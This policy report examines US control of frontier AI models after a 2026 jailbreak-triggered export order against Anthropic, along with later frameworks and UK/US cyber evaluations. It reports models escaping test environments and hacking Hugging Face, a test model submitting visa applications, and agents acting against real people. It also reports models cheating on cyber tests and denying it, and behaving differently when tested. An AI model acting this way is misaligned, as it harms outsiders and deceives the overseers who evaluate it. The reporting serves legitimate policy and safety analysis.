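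The letter could cover people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled designs to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to France. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

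This mechanism probably explains why the order covered only foreigners. A jailbreak is as useful to a criminal in the United States as to one abroad, and officials had demanded by phone that Anthropic take the models down altogether. But export law gave Lutnick authority only over foreigners. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, the ban led to the total shutdown officials had wanted. It is unknown whether they planned this.

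Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's choice of provisions was also strange. He cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it more widely, including to Canadians and Japanese. He did not explain what the military-intelligence use was. He also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

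Four House members from both parties sent a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said this section requires. They also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June.

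### Does using a model over the internet export it?

When someone in Toronto types a question to Fable 5, the model runs on a server and the user receives only the answer, not the weights or source code. Export law applies only if the access itself or the answer counts as controlled technology.

The Harvard essay makes a strong case that access does not count. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners using controlled American technology remotely. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the House thought the bill was necessary because existing rules had not traditionally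 covered such use.

The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers do this. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability just by using it, access looks more like a transfer of technology.

The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, which a computer runs in a translated form called object code. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. The analogy is good, though distillation may well be easier than that kind of reverse engineering. A stronger objection to the government's position seems to be that distillation takes a massive number of questions.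 The risk of distillation would therefore justify limits on heavy automated use, but hardly a ban on a Canadian lawyer using the model to draft a contract.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests the government could also base its case on the models' answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building such a tool, that answer might be an export. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than any kind of answer, and nearly all of their answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all access would therefore have to rest on Anthropic's filters being inadequate, which is also at issue in the argument about the jailbreak.

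Another objection to the order is that the regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely, and Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. However, Anthropic would have trouble arguing both that it has distributed the software to its customers and that they never receive it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, also raises a free speech objection, since earlier court decisions protected published computer code. He told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

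The government's position is much stronger on the weights, because they are plainly technology and giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release. Rozenshtein observes that restricting this access would be counterproductive, because it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick could probably have defended an order about the weights, but his authority over hundreds of millions of ordinary users was doubtful.

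### Could Commerce have used another law?

The obvious alternative was to put advanced models on the public control list. The Biden administration had created a category for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Restoring the category would not have settled whether a customer who uses a model without obtaining its weights has received an export.

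Sanctions law has its own limits, though it looks more promising at first. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers many kinds of transactions with foreigners, and the Treasury has already used it to stop Americans providing some cloud-based services to Russia. But Congress has barred using the act to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also lacks a direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

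A separate order, Executive Order 13873, addresses foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. It was written for imports and requires officials to identify which countries or people are adversaries, so it is a poor basis for cutting off Britain. None of these laws clearly supports the order that Lutnick issued. Reddie (2026) explains the difficulty in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*: "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology."

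### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the judge to throw out the order, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

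Legion argued that the government had exceeded both the 2018 act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Lutnick lifted the controls one week after Legion sued. Legion dropped the case in July, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether using a model remotely is an export.

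The government therefore kept a power that nobody has tested. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Like Anthropic, the next developer to receive a letter can negotiate and perhaps be back online in a few weeks, or sue and wait. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, advises businesses that negotiating may get them a faster and better result. The events of June support that advice, but negotiating also makes a court ruling less likely.

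### Who received a warning?

Anthropic had the Amazon report and at least four hours' notice that Friday, though it says officials gave no details. Amazon and the other companies that called Washington knew something was wrong. Customers learned of the shutdown when it happened. When the House members sent their letter nearly a week later, Duncan (2026) reported that the government still had not officially explained the order.

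Public accounts mention no advance notice to any allied government. Britain's AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so it was one of the few bodies outside the United States that could have given Lutnick an informed second opinion. The 1 p.m. phone call to Anthropic was at 6 p.m. London time, more than four hours before Lutnick's letter arrived. That was enough time to call British officials, though it was already 2 a.m. on Saturday in Tokyo.

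A call would not have settled how severe the jailbreak was, because officials and companies had no common severity scale. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. Governments would be unwise to leave the scoring to companies with a commercial interest in the result, but a shared scale would have let both sides judge the jailbreak by the same criteria on 12 June.

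### What would a narrower order have required?

Lutnick's letter of 26 June is the best evidence that he could have restricted access less. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees in one clause, which he could have included from the start. He could also have attached a list of approved organisations on the first day that included allied testing bodies. G7 leaders discussed a similar idea that month, in the form of a trusted partners scheme.

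He could have left access to Mythos 5 in place. A jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't justify taking Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, away from the vetted defenders it was meant for. The dispute over the Korean company is a more likely explanation, but officials could have resolved that by removing names from the Glasswing list.

An order limited to the countries in the regulation Lutnick cited would have followed the law more closely, but it might have achieved very little because Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. Officials who feared that Chinese hackers would disguise their location had some reason to want a broader order.

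Sorting users by nationality would have been the hardest option, and it was impossible on a Friday evening. Asking each account holder for a passport would not have been enough, because many people reach the model through a sales tool or programming assistant that uses another company's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that businesses might have to trace these connections, including automated agents, and check which foreign employees or contractors could use each one. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, so a future order against foreigners might not shut out Americans as well.

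## Who decides in Washington, and with what powers?

Howard Lutnick signed the June letters to Anthropic, but the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber director were also involved in the dispute. A foreign leader who wants to know how Washington will respond to a new model has several offices to ask, and in 2026 they often wanted different things.

### The White House

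President Trump can overrule almost all of them. He talks mostly about keeping America's lead over China, and in September he said that AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Yet in June he signed an order on government review of new models, twelve days after calling off an earlier draft. Allies therefore can't be sure that a cabinet secretary's promise will hold.

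Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, may be the most useful person for an ally to reach. She met Anthropic's chief executive in April, Executive Order 14409 lists her among the officials to consult about models, and the AI task force Trump set up in the autumn reports to her as well as to him. Vice President Vance's position is less clear. Mythos alarmed him in April, but by late September he was praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

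The National Security Council, where the president and the heads of the security departments normally discuss a crisis, has a small part. The June order gives the president's national security adviser a say in protecting government networks, but does not name the adviser in the section on reviewing models. The Commerce Department also admitted that no interagency review preceded the first letter to Anthropic, which suggests that nobody used the council's usual process. Council staff normally prepare the president's calls with foreign leaders, so they might have to brief him on a review they took no part in.

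Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, seems to belong to the side of the White House that worries most about rules slowing the industry down. Officials must consult him on which models to review. A second order, signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" and asks Kratsios to draft a new legal definition. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order does not change the scope of existing law, which stays the same until Congress amends it. The new definition may still matter, because it could determine which systems a later safety law covers.

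### The Treasury, Commerce and the Pentagon

The Treasury's main interest is the financial system. Secretary Scott Bessent warned the big banks about Mythos on the day of the announcement, and the June order made his department one of three leading the review of models. The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The department had not specifically asked for money for this in its 2027 budget, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

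Commerce has conflicting jobs. It promotes American technology abroad but also restricts exports of dangerous technology. Its testing body, CAISI, needs developers to cooperate, while its export control bureau can threaten them with penalties. The May draft of the order left the Commerce Secretary out of the group of officials to consult, but the signed version added him, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026). Lutnick then acted against Anthropic under export law before the order's process had been set up.

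The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wants the best models for its own use. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, also decides which models qualify for government review.

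The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how badly these interests can clash. The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was fighting the company in court while the Treasury was asking for Mythos and the NSA was preparing to evaluate Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work one day after the government acted against Anthropic over its negotiations. Other developers could see this as a warning about the consequences of refusing the Pentagon.

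### What Executive Order 14409 says

The order selects models only by their hacking ability. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to develop a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, Kratsios, the head of CISA and others. The order's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention biology or chemistry. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would therefore not be covered.

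The order also asks officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can find out whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days is a maximum, and the period ends when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners. News reports often describe it as a minimum wait before public release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), for example, says companies hand over models "at least 30 days" before the public gets them. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners get the model. Some industry officials had wanted to cut the government's period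 to 14 days, according to BGR, but a company in a hurry might have more reason to worry about the wait between partner release and public release.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The suspension of Anthropic's models did not legally contradict this, although the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. The clause only means that this order doesn't create a licensing power. A later clause preserves every power that departments already have under other laws, and Lutnick relied on one of those. Still, a company that read the word "voluntary" on 2 June had good reason to feel misled on 12 June.

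The order also gives nobody a right to sue. If a 30-day review ran to 50 days, the developer could not use the order to get a court to stop it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it builds, including the NSA's classified tests. The Congressional Research Service worries more that a major developer might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the danger. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of every leading model in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

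### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, but OpenAI went through a similar process five weeks before that deadline. Before the limited preview of 26 June, the company showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do, and told officials which partners would take part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open one for that day. On 8 July, the day before the public release, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light".

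Nobody has explained publicly what officials learned between the preview and the public release, or what would have made them refuse. OpenAI supported the June order, so it might have agreed to the delay in any case. But when OpenAI announced its preview, Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic was only two weeks old and Anthropic's general-use model was still offline. This very likely influenced the decision.

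### The July incidents and the August framework

In July the danger came from models that companies were still testing. OpenAI found that one had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported similar incidents within days, and Meta disclosed one in the first week of August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a contractor had set up Meta's test wrongly and accidentally given the model internet access, so that incident was not an escape. Some members of Congress called for a government "kill switch".

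The June order could have done little about any of this, because it provides for a review shortly before release, and the OpenAI incident involved an unreleased model that the company was evaluating. A review that late would not prevent a model from attacking outsiders during earlier safety tests.

On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the new framework. The administration decided not to publish it. The public knows its contents only through leaks and people familiar with the briefing, so the details may be wrong or incomplete.

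According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined the last two conditions. Developers submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to launch, and officials from several agencies review it for up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and the company's employees have only limited access.

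The limit on employees is probably the most useful new element, if the reports are accurate. Companies often use a model internally long before they sell it, and many earlier regulatory proposals ignored this. But the limit applies only during the review, so it would not cover the months of development in which something like the Hugging Face incident can happen.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. DeepSeek, however, was unlikely to send its models to the NSA in any case. Smaller companies that publish their weights fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government seems to have approved them.

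Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the document. The administration has a decent reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. But that reason doesn't apply to the timetable, the list of agencies or the procedure for settling disagreements, which are the parts an allied government would most want to read.

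### The White House Accord and the SI Force

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Under the two-page text, developers of frontier models should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

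A listed company checks its accounts in much the same way, but financial auditors work to standards that the company did not write, and publishing false accounts is illegal. The AI companies agreed to meet regularly and set the standards themselves. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements.

Five days later Trump named the leaders of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who used to run the US stock market regulator. The other three leaders, now vice chairs, are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's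 *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Lutnick, the only official to have ordered a frontier model offline, is not one of the four leaders.

The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can coordinate departments and pressure companies, but any legal order has to come from somebody else.

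The force began putting pressure on AI companies before its first official meeting. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The force then told companies to report and correct rogue behaviour immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but they could not cite a law that requires such reports.

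The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, on biosecurity and other dual-use risks, and on control of models, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account of the meeting.

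Michael is responsible for building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This is awkward for Anthropic, which would be reporting its security failures to a senior official of the department that tried to blacklist it. The company might still report promptly, since an incident it had hidden would look much worse. Allied governments would want the same warnings, but the administration has announced no plan to share them.

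The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the SI Force met the six companies. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is supposed to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have not agreed on a date for the auditors to finish their work.

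The pledges remain voluntary, and officials have announced no penalty for a company that misses these dates. Ferguson's FTC might be able to enforce the pledges indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has brought such cases over broken privacy promises. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord but skipped the audit could face a similar case. This is an inference from the FTC's general powers, and the administration has not proposed it.

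The December meeting also dealt with a scare over AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data. The White House said that the task force and the companies had "reiterated" the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A joint public assessment by six rival companies and the government could be very useful in a crisis, though other governments would still have to decide whether to believe it.

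### Is this licensing without a law?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now controls which frontier models reach the public, when, and who gets them first, without explicit authority from Congress. It cites the order against Anthropic, the delay and approval of GPT-5.6, and the secret framework, all between June and August. The center openly opposes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the right, also complained of a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more burdensome than Biden's approach.

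The administration presents its policy as a partnership. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts the administration's "hand-in-hand" work with industry and Biden's "top-down" regulation, and denies that the government picks winners and losers. A stronger argument than the fact sheet offers is that models improve so quickly that a threshold written into law in June might be useless by December, and that engineers may be more candid with a partner than with a regulator. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed the August plan as a potentially important step, though he asked for defined criteria and timelines.

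A normal licensing system has published criteria, reasons for each decision and usually an appeal. The American arrangement lacks these, but OpenAI still waited for the go-ahead before its general release, and the Commerce Department has reminded companies that it has "tools" to use if they don't follow the voluntary process. For the best closed models, "de facto licensing" seems to fairly describe what happened in June and July. It is an exaggeration for weaker models and for open-weight ones, which the framework apparently doesn't cover. The evidence also comes from just two developers. There is no public example of a company declining a review and releasing its model anyway, which would be a better test.

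The Center for American Progress worries most about abuse. It imagines a president giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a competitor of a company in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The immediate problem for other governments is that they cannot read the rules, so they have to predict the decisions of a few officials.

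### What could the president do in an emergency?

If a model were causing serious damage and its American developer refused to withdraw it, neither the SI Force nor the June order could compel the company to do so. Trump would need to use a power that Congress has already granted, and those outside export law are rather poorly suited to this purpose.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders that he considers necessary for national defence, which by law includes protecting critical infrastructure. He could try to make a developer put urgent government work first, such as finding flaws in the software that hospitals use. But the act is designed to secure supplies, and here the president wants a model withdrawn. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence,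 and that the government cannot meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. He would find it hard to show that a model is scarce when anyone can use it through a website.

Two less familiar parts of the act might help more. One lets the government demand information from industry. In 2023 Biden issued an order under the act that made developers report on their most powerful models and the results of safety tests, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The other lets competitors coordinate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law, if the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Rival developers that agreed to hold back similar models might need this protection. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the 2018 renewal ran only to September 2025, so officials would first have to check which powers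 were in force.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. These powers would work well against a foreign group using a model to attack American banks, but would be poorly suited to an American company whose model malfunctioned in California, even if the act did not exempt informational materials. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, so an administration can't count on judges to read it broadly.

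CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect vulnerable systems when it sees a substantial threat to their security. It could do this within hours, but its orders don't bind private companies, states or the military. Under the June order, CISA must make defensive tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which don't have to use them.

Prosecutors can also act if they have a suspect and evidence of a crime, and the June order tells them to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into a computer, so it would be difficult to apply to a developer whose model broke out of a test by itself. Finally, the government can stop buying from a company, but when the Pentagon tried to go further with Anthropic, a federal judge ruled its measures illegal.

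Even combined, these laws do not clearly allow a president to switch off an American company's model for American users. A ban on foreign users, like the one in June, might not cut off Americans either if the company could check users' nationality.

### What Congress could change

Congress could create the missing power, and several members want to. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, objects to having this work "buried inside the national security apparatus", where the June order put much of it. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also responds to last summer's concerns. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule him. Even the White House Accord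 says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

Members of Congress have so far influenced events mainly through letters, hearings and bills. In the week of an announcement they could do little more than ask questions, because even a popular bill takes more than a week to pass. They also control federal spending, and the June order relies on existing budgets.

A foreign government negotiating with the White House has its own reason to care about legislation, because a president can withdraw a commitment that rests only on an executive order. Trump, for example, rescinded Biden's main AI order on the day he returned to office.

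## How would leaders find out what the model can do?

A head of government would probably learn about a new model from a briefing of a page or two. Ideally, the company has already reported what the model can do, a government institute has tested it, and intelligence agencies have judged who might misuse it and how soon. In June, officials instead acted on a jailbreak that Amazon's chief executive had told them about only the day before.

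### The company's own account

The developer reports first because nobody else has used the model. It may exaggerate to attract customers and investors, or play down a danger that would delay a release. It may also not know what the model can do, as OpenAI discovered in July when one of its models broke out of a test.

By June there was enough public evidence on Mythos Preview's abilities for the research group Epoch AI to compile it in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of standard hacking tests. That could mean Anthropic had exaggerated, or that GPT-5.5 was more dangerous than people had realised. A leader who had only the two companies' statements couldn't tell which was true.

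### Getting hold of the model

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn. Its 5 May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had since renegotiated those to match the Trump administration's priorities.

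Under the May agreements, companies can give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who had found a jailbreak. Testers can also work in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). But the agreements are voluntary, and Congress has not given the centre a permanent legal basis.

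CAISI is also small, and its leadership has been unstable. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Collin Burns, its director in April, held the job for four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (Khanna, 2026). In early November, the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still running CAISI as well as NIST.

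Allies have another reason for caution. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's duties. So the American officials best placed to warn allies about a model are also supposed to resist the rules those allies might write in response.

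AISI belongs to Britain's science and technology department and also depends on companies' cooperation. Politico's sources said the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to give AISI their new models until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The companies released the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

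A senior US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, so the policy is either newer than the official suggested or lets Britain test models after the Americans have. AISI still has some access, and by December it was publishing results for two newer OpenAI models. In a crisis, though, British ministers could have to decide what to do about a model that their own experts had never used.

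### What government testers found in 2026

AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. One was a set of "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

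Each of those tasks tests one skill, but a real attack may need dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A full attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of ten attempts.

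The result showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The range had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended network.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot had released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, after which nobody could recall them. The two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

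Testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working attack. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 also trailed the American leaders on The Last Ones, a cyber range, though it finished the range once. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

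UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability was based only on the browser test. They also ran the American models with safeguards off, so the comparison shows each model's maximum capability rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

| Model | Tested | Average steps (of 32) | Full takeovers |
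|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | not given | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | by July | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models | by July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

By the summer, The Last Ones was too easy to distinguish between the best models, so AISI built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve runs. GPT-6 Astra completed eleven before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes'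 *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

That makes the April result somewhat less reassuring. AISI said then that it couldn't tell whether a model would succeed against better defences. Less than eight months later two models did, at least in a simulation.

### Why a failed test proves so little

A single successful takeover of a test network shows that a model can take over that network, but a failed attempt has many possible explanations besides a lack of ability.

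The simplest reason a test can miss a capability is chance. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, testers who give it ten independent attempts will see only failures about 90 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 10). An attacker who tried 300 times would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Testers are usually short of time and computing power, whereas a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may be able to keep trying for months.

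Testers can also stop too early. AISI limited each run on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the skill in question. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, a newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). A minister who had heard in April that the model "failed the industrial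 test" would have been misinformed by mid-May.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a low score may be deliberate. High scores can mislead too. AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and caught all five, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that finds the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown that it can hack, so someone needs to read the record of even a single success to see how the model achieved it.

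Testing can itself go wrong. In August AISI reported that agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people, using internet access that AISI had given them so that they had the same tools as an attacker. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Pausing was right, but if a major announcement had come in those weeks, Britain's testers could not have run the tests that mattered most.

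Negative results are still decent evidence when several skilled teams, working with the model's safeguards off and a large budget, all fail to find a dangerous ability. A briefing that says "testers found no dangerous ability" should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, how long they spent, and which version of the model they tested.

### From a test score to a warning

A test measures what a model can do in a laboratory. Leaders also need to know whether hostile groups have the model or something like it, what they would attack, and how soon. Intelligence agencies try to answer these questions by combining test results with intercepted communications, reports of attacks and knowledge of particular hacking groups.

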